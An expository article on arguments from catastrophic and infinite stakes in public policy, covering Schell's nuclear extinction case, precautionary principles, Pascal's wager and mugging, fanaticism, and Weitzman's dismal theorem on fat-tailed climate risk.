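# Catastrophic and infinite stakes in public arguments about risk

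## Catastrophic stakes in policy argument: the basic terms

People argue from catastrophic stakes when they support a public policy by pointing to a possible loss they consider great enough to outweigh or override ordinary considerations such as cost and probability. People have argued this way about nuclear weapons, pesticides, genetically modified crops, climate change and artificial intelligence. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study these arguments partly because the dangers may be real, and partly because the arguments can make it hard to discuss what a remedy costs, how likely the harm is, or whether a different remedy would work better.

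### Schell's case against nuclear weapons

In a well-known example from the Cold War, Schell (1982) argued in *The Fate of the Earth* that the world had to give up its nuclear weapons because a full-scale nuclear war could end the human species.

The harm is extinction, which Schell counted as two losses, the death of everyone alive and the cancellation of all future generations. To separate them, he asked readers of *The Fate of the Earth* to imagine a substance that sterilises everyone and does nothing else. The species would die out without anyone's life being shortened.

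Schell's evidence that nuclear war could cause extinction came largely from studies of the ozone layer. Large nuclear explosions produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone and let in more ultraviolet light. Schell cited a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, which estimated that ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere could reach 70%. At that level, people outdoors would burn badly within about ten minutes, and many animals might go blind. Schell did not call extinction certain, and his case relied as much on how little anyone knew as on what scientists had found. He acknowledged that war might never come, that the two sides might hold back some weapons, and that the natural world might prove resilient.

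Schell's remedy was complete disarmament, conventional as well as nuclear, and a new political system in which states gave up their sovereignty and settled disputes without war. At a minimum, he wanted an immediate freeze on new nuclear weapons.

Finally, Schell argued that we have no right to treat extinction like the risks of everyday life. The stake is infinite, he wrote, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people must act as though they knew that nuclear war would end the species. He compared their position to that of passengers on a bus heading for a cliff, who would not stop to hold a seminar.

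These parts are best kept separate because any of them can fail while the others hold, and Schell's critics attacked different ones. Brian Martin, a mathematician active in the peace movement, disputed the evidence in *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983). He pointed out that the superpowers were switching to smaller warheads, which put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Schell had imagined 10,000 megatons falling on the United States, but the whole Soviet arsenal came to perhaps 7,500. Martin's own worst case was about 500 million people killed directly, conceivably several hundred million more through hunger and economic breakdown, and some 4 billion survivors. The question remained open because, as Martin acknowledged, other scientists had just calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests might block sunlight for months. But he also objected to Schell's method, and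 that criticism holds up well, since Schell would introduce a worst case as a possibility and then, some pages later, reason from it as if it were a fact.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan instead questioned the comparison, in *The End of the Future*, a review in the London Review of Books. If extinction is supremely bad because it prevents a vast number of good lives, then deciding not to settle a second planet, which would prevent about as many, should be just as bad. McMahan doubted that Schell would accept this. Schell therefore needed another reason to set extinction apart from other losses, and McMahan found only partial ones in the book.

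The sociologist Dennis Wrong, writing in Partisan Review (1983), thought the danger of nuclear war was an unanswerable justification for campaigning against it, but that this did not exempt a freeze, or any other proposal, from criticism on military or technical grounds. A terrible harm is a reason to look for a remedy, but people need other grounds for choosing a particular one.

### Very large, infinite and incomparable losses

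In his key paragraph, Schell conflates three claims that people still often confuse: that the loss is very large, that it is infinite, and that nobody may compare it with anything else.

A very large loss is still finite, and its size can be estimated, if only roughly. Martin's figure of 500 million deaths is one such estimate, and Martin thought it reason enough to oppose preparations for nuclear war. An opponent can reply that the figure is too high or the odds too low, and either objection bears on how much the policy is worth. Much current writing on catastrophe also relies on estimates of size and probability. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, rest their case on standard cost-benefit analysis, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 10% chance of extinction is the kind of probability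 people reason about every day.

Schell offered infinity as a "mathematical analogy", but Taleb, Read and colleagues mean it much more literally in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever is an infinite harm. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can balance it. They apply this reasoning only to what they call ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss on a global scale. They put genetically modified crops in that class and treat nuclear power as a more limited danger.

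Permanent does not have to mean infinite, though. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh, in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), also treats extinction as the loss of everything that would have followed. But Leigh uses a standard economic formula that adds up human welfare over time and gives later years less weight. If the weights shrink fast enough, the total is finite, and so is the loss when the future disappears from it. (Whether later lives *should* get less weight is a separate dispute, and Leigh has doubts about it.)

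Someone who calls a loss incomparable is refusing to compare it with other things, without assigning it a number. For example, a person can refuse to weigh a child's life against a sum of money without believing that the life has infinite value in any mathematical sense. Better estimates will not change this person's mind, because they object to the comparison itself.

### Terms from economics and regulation

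Analysts who do weigh risks usually start from *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, and that a failure would kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.1.

Nobody can die by a tenth, of course. The figure is the average one would see over a great many such dams.

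*Cost-benefit analysis* compares a policy's expected benefits with its costs, usually in money. US federal agencies have had to do this for their major regulations since 1993. In February 2025 the White House budget office reinstated its 2003 instructions for these analyses, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

Analysts compare deaths with dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If people will pay $14,200 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is 1,000 times that, or $14.2 million. This is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. It is not the amount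 anyone would accept in exchange for a particular person's life.

In the dam example, 0.1 expected deaths a year at $14.2 million each come to $1.42 million a year. If a failure would also destroy $580 million of property, the expected loss rises by $0.58 million, to $2 million a year. Repairs that removed the danger would pass the test at $1.5 million a year and fail it at $5 million. If engineers then found that the true chance of failure was 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would drop to $200,000 a year and even the cheaper repairs would fail. People can challenge every number here, as well as the choice of repairs. The calculation would still work if the damage were a million times larger, but if the damage were infinite, neither the engineers' finding nor the price of the repairs would make any difference.

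The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before the science is settled. The entry *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two standard versions. Under the weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow that rule and still reject a measure as too expensive. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under this version, precautionary measures *should* be taken against threats to health or the environment even if cause and effect remain unproven, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. It still leaves room for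 discussion, because it also requires an open, democratic process and a look at the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a vast scale, such as tens of millions of deaths. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, uses a narrower definition of existential risk, limited to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed global catastrophic risks for the government at the research organisation RAND, describe them as covering events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization". On either definition, a war that killed 500 million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild, which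 would be impossible after extinction.

### Four ways to end a debate

Critics of catastrophic arguments often complain that they end debate. That can mean at least four things.

Once listeners accept that a loss would be infinite, the argument may leave them nothing to weigh, because no cost or probability can change the answer. Taleb and colleagues write that everything else in the equation "ceases to matter".

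Weighing costs and benefits may also become shameful. Even when the numbers are available, a person who asks about them seems to be putting a price on something that decent people do not price. Psychologists call such things sacred values.

A third possibility is that the decision moves to a body that does not deliberate in public, such as a military command or a closed committee. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside normal politics, such as this one. The scientist James Lovelock came close to asking for such a measure in 2010, when he suggested that climate change might require putting "democracy on hold for a while", a remark quoted in *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal. Schell warned that once people started breaking rules in the name of survival,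 they would break all of them.

Lastly, listeners may disengage without being persuaded by either side. Martin worried that fear of extinction would paralyse people when the peace movement needed them to act.

These endings can occur separately. A closed committee may shut out the public but still weigh costs and probabilities in great detail. An audience can tire of a warning even when its numbers are modest.

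All four differ from a debate that ends because one side has shown it is right. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) opened with a fable about a town that pesticides had ruined. *The “save the earth!” narrative creates a narrative trap for climate advocates* (Laird, 2022) places the book at the start of modern apocalyptic writing on the environment. Laird notes that scientific studies confirmed Carson's criticism of the pesticide DDT within a few years, and that the government had sharply restricted its use by the end of the decade. Anyone who doubted the conclusion could check the studies for mistakes, and a serious mistake would have been grounds for reopening the question. Under Schell's rule, by contrast, evidence that extinction was unlikely would change nothing, because even a small chance counts morally as a certainty.

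### Apocalyptic rhetoric in American politics

Apocalyptic rhetoric has a long history in American politics, and both parties have used it. The political scientist Alison McQueen traced some of this history in a Stanford News interview, *Stanford political scientist studies apocalyptic political rhetoric*. Many of the Puritans who crossed the Atlantic believed they were escaping the wars of the last days. As the Civil War approached, Abraham Lincoln said of slavery that the cup of iniquity was full and the vials of wrath would be poured out. Just before the 1912 Republican convention, Theodore Roosevelt told supporters, "We stand at Armageddon and we battle for the Lord." George W. Bush, a Republican, called the attacks of September 11 a "day of fire", and Al Gore, a Democrat, has compared recent floods and storms to a nature hike through the Book of Revelation.

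McQueen thinks such language can rouse people to face a real danger but also gives them false moral clarity. People who see themselves in a final battle against evil become more willing to use terrible means. McQueen bases this view on a reading of history and of a few political thinkers, which doesn't show how often the language has that effect.

The essay in Breakthrough Journal goes further, treating the long record of failed predictions as a reason to doubt that apocalyptic belief responds to real danger. In October 1844, tens of thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller waited on hilltops for a Second Coming that did not happen. In the 1970s, some scientists expected city dwellers to need gas masks within a decade. Failures like the gas-mask prediction are evidence against the forecasters and their methods, but they are much weaker evidence against the possibility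 of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

A catastrophic claim can be true regardless of how someone frames it. Warnings about lesser disasters, which leave witnesses, have sometimes been right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded a danger to the lungs because there was no scientific proof, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Leigh's lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that a new disease could spread quickly. When COVID-19 arrived, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests.

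## How an infinite loss overrides every other consideration

The idea that any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite cost is much older than the debate over genetically modified crops. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning to argue for belief in God. Philosophers have since found many flaws in his argument, and most of their objections apply equally to arguments about nuclear war or genetic engineering.

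### Pascal's wager

Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and that people should wager on God anyway. Nobody can believe at will, so he advised doubters to act like believers, by attending mass and taking holy water, until belief came. The philosopher Alan Hájek sets out the modern version of the argument in *Pascal’s Wager*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It starts from a table of what each choice is worth:

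| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The infinite entry is salvation, and the other three are finite numbers, whose size turns out not to matter. Two further premises are that a rational person gives God's existence some probability *p* above zero, and that a rational person chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Wagering for God then has an expected value of

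*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × f₁ = ∞,

while wagering against God has a finite one.

Pascal first supposed that the chance of God's existence was one half, but realised that he didn't need the figure. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion reaches the same conclusion as someone who puts it at one half. The size of a believer's sacrifices doesn't matter either, as long as they are finite. The argument fails only for people who put the chance at exactly zero, which is hard to justify for anything one cannot rule out.

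The classical versions of decision theory exclude infinite values because they behave oddly. Normally, a gamble becomes gradually less attractive as the chance of winning falls, until it is worth exactly as much as a given sum of money. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, consider a choice between one dollar and a chance of salvation. The gamble is worth more than the dollar at every probability above zero, however small, and less at zero, so no probability makes the two equal in value.

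### The catastrophe principle

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson divided precautionary principles into three parts (Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). The *damage condition* specifies the harm. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much evidence is needed that an activity would cause it. The *remedy* is what people must then do, which could range from funding research to banning the activity. Both the Rio and the Wingspread versions have these three parts.

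In the extreme case, Manson's *catastrophe principle*, the mere possibility of catastrophic damage is enough to require the remedy. Hájek gives an example from the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument, which he attributed to someone named Mazzocchi, that all such research should be banned if the creation of a killer bacterium had "even the smallest possibility of occurring".

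The principle contains no numbers, but an infinite loss would justify it by the same reasoning as in the wager. A ban corresponds to religious belief, and the benefits lost to the ban correspond to the pleasures a believer gives up.

Suppose that banning some activity would cost $10 billion, and that permitting it carries a probability *p* of an infinite loss. The expected loss from permitting it is *p* × ∞, which is infinite. The ban therefore has the lower expected loss whether *p* is 0.1 or 10⁻³⁰, and this would still be true if the ban cost $10 trillion.

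Now suppose the ban itself has a tiny probability *q* of leading to catastrophe. The expected loss from the ban becomes $10 billion + *q* × ∞, which is also infinite. Expected loss can no longer rank the two options, even if *p* is one half and *q* is one in a trillion.

If the loss is finite, its size and probability matter again. A catastrophe costing $10¹⁵ is equivalent to about 70 million deaths at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million each. If *q* is 10⁻⁹, the risk of that catastrophe adds only $1 million to the ban's expected cost.

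| Loss in a catastrophe | Probability if permitted (*p*) | Probability if banned (*q*) | Expected loss if permitted | Expected loss if banned | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Any above 0 | 0 | Infinite | $10 billion | Ban |
| Infinite | Any above 0 | Any above 0 | Infinite | Infinite | No ranking |
| $10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | $1 billion | $10.001 billion | Permit |
| $10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | $100 billion | $10.001 billion | Ban |

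The two sides break even at a probability of about 1 in 100,000. As with the dam, better evidence or a cheaper remedy could change the answer.

### Many gods and dangerous remedies

The best-known objection to Pascal is that there are many gods one might wager on. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as well this way. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a more awkward possibility, a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If people must take every possibility of infinite reward or punishment seriously, that includes this one, and they can't use the wager to decide what to do.

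Manson makes the same objection to the catastrophe principle, with remedies in place of gods. For all anyone knows, the remedy may also cause a catastrophe. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression that brings militarist governments to power, and those governments start a nuclear war. Conversely, Rendall adds, if the United States burned as much fossil fuel as it could, voters might rebel and elect the country's first Green government, or benevolent aliens might finally step in.

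Neither story is likely, but the catastrophe principle only requires a story to be possible. Restricting the principle to remedies that could not themselves be catastrophic would rule out every remedy, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to disqualify one.

Defenders of Pascal have a better reply, that probability can break the tie. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers hold that the many-gods objection is a formal problem for the wager but not a substantive one. According to Hájek and Jackson, Jackson and Rogers compare a 0.9 chance of an infinite good with a 0.1 chance of the same good. By the usual arithmetic, both are worth infinity, so a person should be indifferent between them. But clearly nobody should be indifferent, so the usual arithmetic is wrong for infinite goods.

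This seems right, and it restores the case for the ban in the example, since 10⁻⁴ is far more than 10⁻⁹. But the advocate of the ban now needs evidence that the activity is more dangerous than the remedy, and Pascal's argument was supposed to work without evidence.

The reply also ignores the finite losses a ban might cause. If probability decides between infinite losses, then a ban that lowers the chance of catastrophe from two in a trillion to one in a trillion is worth any finite loss. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* similarly argues that, unless a precautionary rule contains a proviso to prevent it, even a slight increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. The article considers two kinds of proviso and argues that each breaks a different condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

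### Every action has a chance of the infinite outcome

Hájek, following Antony Duff, raises a further objection to Pascal's wager that doesn't depend on rival gods. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this strategy has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins.

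Even without setting up a gamble, someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinity. The same is true of someone who tries hard to avoid belief, because the effort might fail. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected value, and Pascal's premises, even if granted, give no reason to choose one over another.

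Bradley Monton replied that a person who tosses the coin and gets tails is back at the start, with the same reason to toss again. Someone who keeps tossing will eventually get heads. But this doesn't hold for every gamble. If the person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, wagering for God only on a 1, the chance of ever doing so is one half. The tie-breaker that Jackson and Rogers recommend is a better answer, because wagering outright gives a higher chance of salvation than having a hamburger.

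Hájek's point is a stronger objection to the catastrophe principle than Manson's stories about depressions and militarists are. No real ban reduces a risk to zero, for the ordinary reason that smugglers may carry on with the activity or another country may permit it. Any remaining chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss under the ban infinite, so by Pascal's arithmetic a strict ban is no better than a lax one.

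An infinite value still overrides every other consideration for someone who gives Pascal's whole line of thought a very low probability. If they think there is even a tiny chance that Pascal described their situation correctly, that chance multiplied by infinity is still infinite. Hájek calls this Pascal's Revenge. To avoid it, a person has to reject infinite values altogether or change how decision theory handles them.

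### What Manson left out

Manson objects to one extreme principle, and the natural response is to require more evidence before the principle applies. Turner and Hartzell think this requirement creates problems that Manson overlooked. If this knowledge condition is too strict, the principle no longer covers the cases of unsettled science that its supporters had in mind.

If the condition is too loose, it becomes hard to choose a remedy. The less anyone understands about how an activity causes harm, the less they can know about which measure would prevent it. Turner and Hartzell list four different kinds of measure that might count as precaution: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent, and preparing to repair it afterwards. A regulator who knows only that catastrophe is possible has no way to choose among these.

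Another objection to the precautionary principle is that most versions set no upper limit on precaution, since people can nearly always imagine one more safeguard. Adding the word "cost-effective" sets a limit, but someone then has to work out which measures are cost-effective, and that takes the kind of analysis that many supporters of the principle wanted to avoid.

Turner and Hartzell conclude that precautionary principles are plausible only when vague. If this means that no precise rule can work, it is too sweeping, because they examined only one popular formulation, the Wingspread version, and their own revisions of it. But their complaint fits the way people often argue. An advocate can defend the modest claim that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, then demand a ban that only the catastrophe principle would support.

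### Acting on a warning one doubts

In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller uses the resemblance to Pascal, which some find embarrassing, to defend precaution. Some models of global systems predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue, but the models are uncertain. Haller has some sympathy with the argument that people have an ethical duty to avoid catastrophe, whatever that requires. For people who are not persuaded by it, he offers reasons of self-interest, modelled on the arguments of Pascal and the American philosopher William James. His argument does not require anyone to be convinced by the models.

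Haller is right that people can have good reason to act on a warning they think is probably wrong. They do so whenever they insure a house. Rendall works through a case in which two advisers disagree about the danger of fire. Suppose that one puts the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, and that the owner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right and the second 40%. The combined chance is

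0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046.

If the insurance is worth $500,000 to the owner after a fire, its expected value is $230 a year. The owner should buy it at $200, even though the less worried adviser is probably right.

But the owner should not buy the insurance at $300. The case for insurance depends on the premium and on how much trust each adviser deserves, so it doesn't support the idea that a catastrophic warning makes such details irrelevant. Rendall accepts this for global risks too. He argues that the ruin of the planet would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. He thinks they favour cutting emissions, because greenhouse gases do harm through a well-understood mechanism and the story of depression and nuclear war has nothing comparable behind it.

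### Pascal's mugging

A large enough finite loss can also override every other consideration, so giving up infinity does not quite solve the problem. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal only needed to persuade a finite number of actual people. Among those who give God's existence a probability above zero, someone must give the lowest, and a finite reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade the rest. Similarly, if nobody at a public hearing puts the chance of some catastrophe below one in a trillion, an advocate of the $10 billion ban can persuade them all by citing any loss greater than $10²².

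The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in a 2007 post on the forum LessWrong, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2009. In Bostrom's story, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten to bring a weapon. He offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is

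10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

and the money in the wallet is worth only one. Pascal pays.

If Pascal had thought the mugger a thousand times less likely to keep his promise, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as much. This works as long as Pascal's trust falls more slowly than the promise grows. Hájek and Jackson add that the argument doesn't need a mugger. Any stranger in a stadium might have the same powers, so Pascal should apparently offer his wallet to strangers.

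One reply is that some other mugger might give the same reward for keeping the wallet. This is the many-gods objection with finite numbers, and it works better here because two equal chances of the same finite reward cancel out. But if there is even a slight reason to think one reward more likely than the other, a big enough reward will magnify the difference until it determines the choice.

It is tempting to say that nobody should ever act on such a small chance. Hájek and Jackson describe a case that makes this harder to accept. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and will release it in exchange for your wallet if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but paying seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. What the two cases differ in is the evidence. Snow is a known kind of event with a known kind of cause,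 whereas the only support for the mugger's magic is his word. (Whether warnings about AI resemble the mugger's promise is a matter of dispute.)

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the general view behind the mugging *fanaticism*. It holds that for any finite good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some greater finite good for which a chance of that size is better than having the lesser good for certain.

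Fanaticism follows directly from expected value if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Suppose the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a larger number. The gamble has the higher expected value once the larger number passes 10 million. If the chance were 1 in 10 trillion, that threshold would only be a billion times higher.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that this difficulty is not limited to expected value. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, which looks like a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds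 a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

Each trade seems to be an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. There are three ways to respond. One is to accept the last ticket, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it *recklessness*). Another is to refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. They call this *timidity*. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the first two.

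### Putting a limit on value

The simplest way to be timid is to suppose that value has an upper limit. If a million years of happy life is close to the best anyone could have, the devil can't make the ticket much better by offering more years, and the mugger's larger promises are no more tempting than his smaller ones. The corresponding idea for public risks is a limit on how bad things can get. With such a limit, the advocate of the ban could not rescue a weak case simply by raising the estimated loss.

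Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Further years of suffering do not seem less bad because many came before them. With such a limit, once a disaster was terrible enough, another with a thousand times as many victims would be barely worse.

They also argue that timidity conflicts with some easy judgments about saving lives. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 people if it is. An engineer proposes a new design that would save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That is surely an improvement. The next design saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails. Each change looked like an improvement, but together they have reduced the chance of saving anyone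 from 10% to 9.9%, and a timid theory may imply that no number of additional lives could justify that reduction.

A limit on value also makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. If a great deal of good had happened long ago in other galaxies, the total value in the universe might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, makes the same objection using events in ancient Egypt. A *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum explains the underlying principle that adding the same fixed outcome to two options should not change which of them is better. A government deciding on a ban therefore shouldn't need to know what happened in ancient Egypt.

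The practical effect depends on where the limit is. A limit far beyond anything that could happen on Earth barely affects ordinary decisions, but it leaves an advocate wide scope to make tiny probabilities count. A lower limit protects better against the mugger but makes real disasters seem closer in size than they are.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The other main proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, suggested this in a 1714 letter, and some philosophers still defend it. It appeals to regulators, who cannot investigate every conceivable risk.

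The first difficulty with ignoring tiny probabilities is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Ten years of happy life might have a probability of one half, but those years could go in countless ways, each with a tiny probability. People who ignored every one of these would have to treat the ten years as worthless. A regulator could likewise dismiss the danger of a pandemic by dividing it into enough separate strains.

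Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at both ends except to break ties, rather than judging each outcome separately. A regulator who set aside the worst one-millionth of the possibilities could no longer dismiss a pandemic by dividing it into outcomes that are each improbable enough to ignore.

A threshold still creates a sharp cut-off. If it were one in a million, a chance of extinction slightly above that would count and one slightly below would not, though no scientist could tell the two apart. Wilkinson lists this sensitivity to tiny differences in probability among the main problems with rejecting fanaticism. Petra Kosonen, whose work Hájek and Jackson report, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can also be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

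### Living with fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. He adds that those who reject it must often fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he has since defended the argument from remote events against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Others remain opposed, and Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), a further response, appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*.

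Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads back to Pascal's wager, because it ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward. It also conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. And if people deal with doubts about ethics by maximising expected value, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that fanaticism is true has to act as if it is.

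An expected value can also be infinite when every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), and the number of possible results is unlimited, so the total is infinite. Yet most people would not pay more than $20 to play. Similarly, the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives climate catastrophe an unlimited expected loss, because the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes may shrink too slowly to offset the damage.

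In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the devil's tickets. He thinks decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational, as they managed without it for most of history. That is a sensible way to deal with a mugger, but it is less help to a regulator weighing a $10 billion ban against a one-in-a-million risk, who must still decide and justify the decision.

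## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the dispute over climate catastrophe

The dismal theorem derives an infinite value from finite inputs. A regulator therefore cannot avoid it by refusing to put an infinite value into a cost-benefit analysis, which would be enough to block Pascal's wager. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) takes a model that economists use routinely and adds only the assumption that nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The model then implies that society should be willing to give up everything it has for protection against catastrophe.

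### From finite inputs to an infinite price

The model compares the present with a time about two centuries away. Consumption, C, stands for everything people get to use or enjoy after subtracting the damage from climate change, and today's level counts as 1. Weitzman measures how well off people are, which economists call utility, with the standard formula

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η).

The number η (eta) measures how much people dislike risk. Weitzman thinks 2 is a plausible value, which makes utility equal to −1/C. If today's consumption is set to 1, halving it lowers utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers utility to −4. As consumption nears zero, utility falls without limit. An extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as consumption falls. To people living on a hundredth of today's consumption, it would be worth 10,000 times as much as it is now.

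Even if the possible harm is unlimited, the *expected* harm is finite when the worst outcomes are rare enough. Suppose a disaster of grade k does 4^k units of harm. The table compares two ways the probability of a disaster might fall as its grade rises.

| Grade (k) | Harm (4^k) | Probability if 2^−k | Adds to expected harm | Probability if 8^−k | Adds to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
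| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/512 | 1/8 |
| 10 | About 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,024 | About 1 in 1 billion | 1/1,024 |
| All grades | | | Infinite | | 1 |

If the probability only halves at each grade, each grade adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. If the probability falls eightfold, each grade adds half as much as the one before, and the total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An analyst who stopped at grade 10 would miss only about a thousandth of the total in the eightfold case. In the halving case, the analyst would get 2,046, and continuing to grade 20 would raise that to about 2.1 million.

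Statisticians call the far end of a probability distribution its tail. In a *thin tail*, such as that of the bell-shaped normal distribution, probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a *fat tail*, extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one curve of each kind to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide:

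| Warming of at least | Fat tail (Pareto distribution) | Thin tail (normal distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves agree where scientists have most of their evidence, but at 10°C the fat one gives a probability 20,000 times higher.

Weitzman expects a fat tail because people have to estimate the spread of the possibilities as well as the average. Suppose that Y, the logarithm of future consumption, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If scientists knew s, the tail would be thin. In practice they infer s from a limited number of observations, and the true value might be larger than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More data make the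 tail thinner but never as thin as the normal one, because disasters are too rare to provide many observations.

Weitzman then asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. If s is known, the answer is

β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²),

where β is a discount for the passage of time. This is a finite number. If s has to be estimated, the chance of a very low Y shrinks only as a power, 1/|Y|^m, where m depends on how much people already know. Meanwhile the value of the extra unit grows exponentially, as e^(η|Y|). Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the answer is infinite however large m is.

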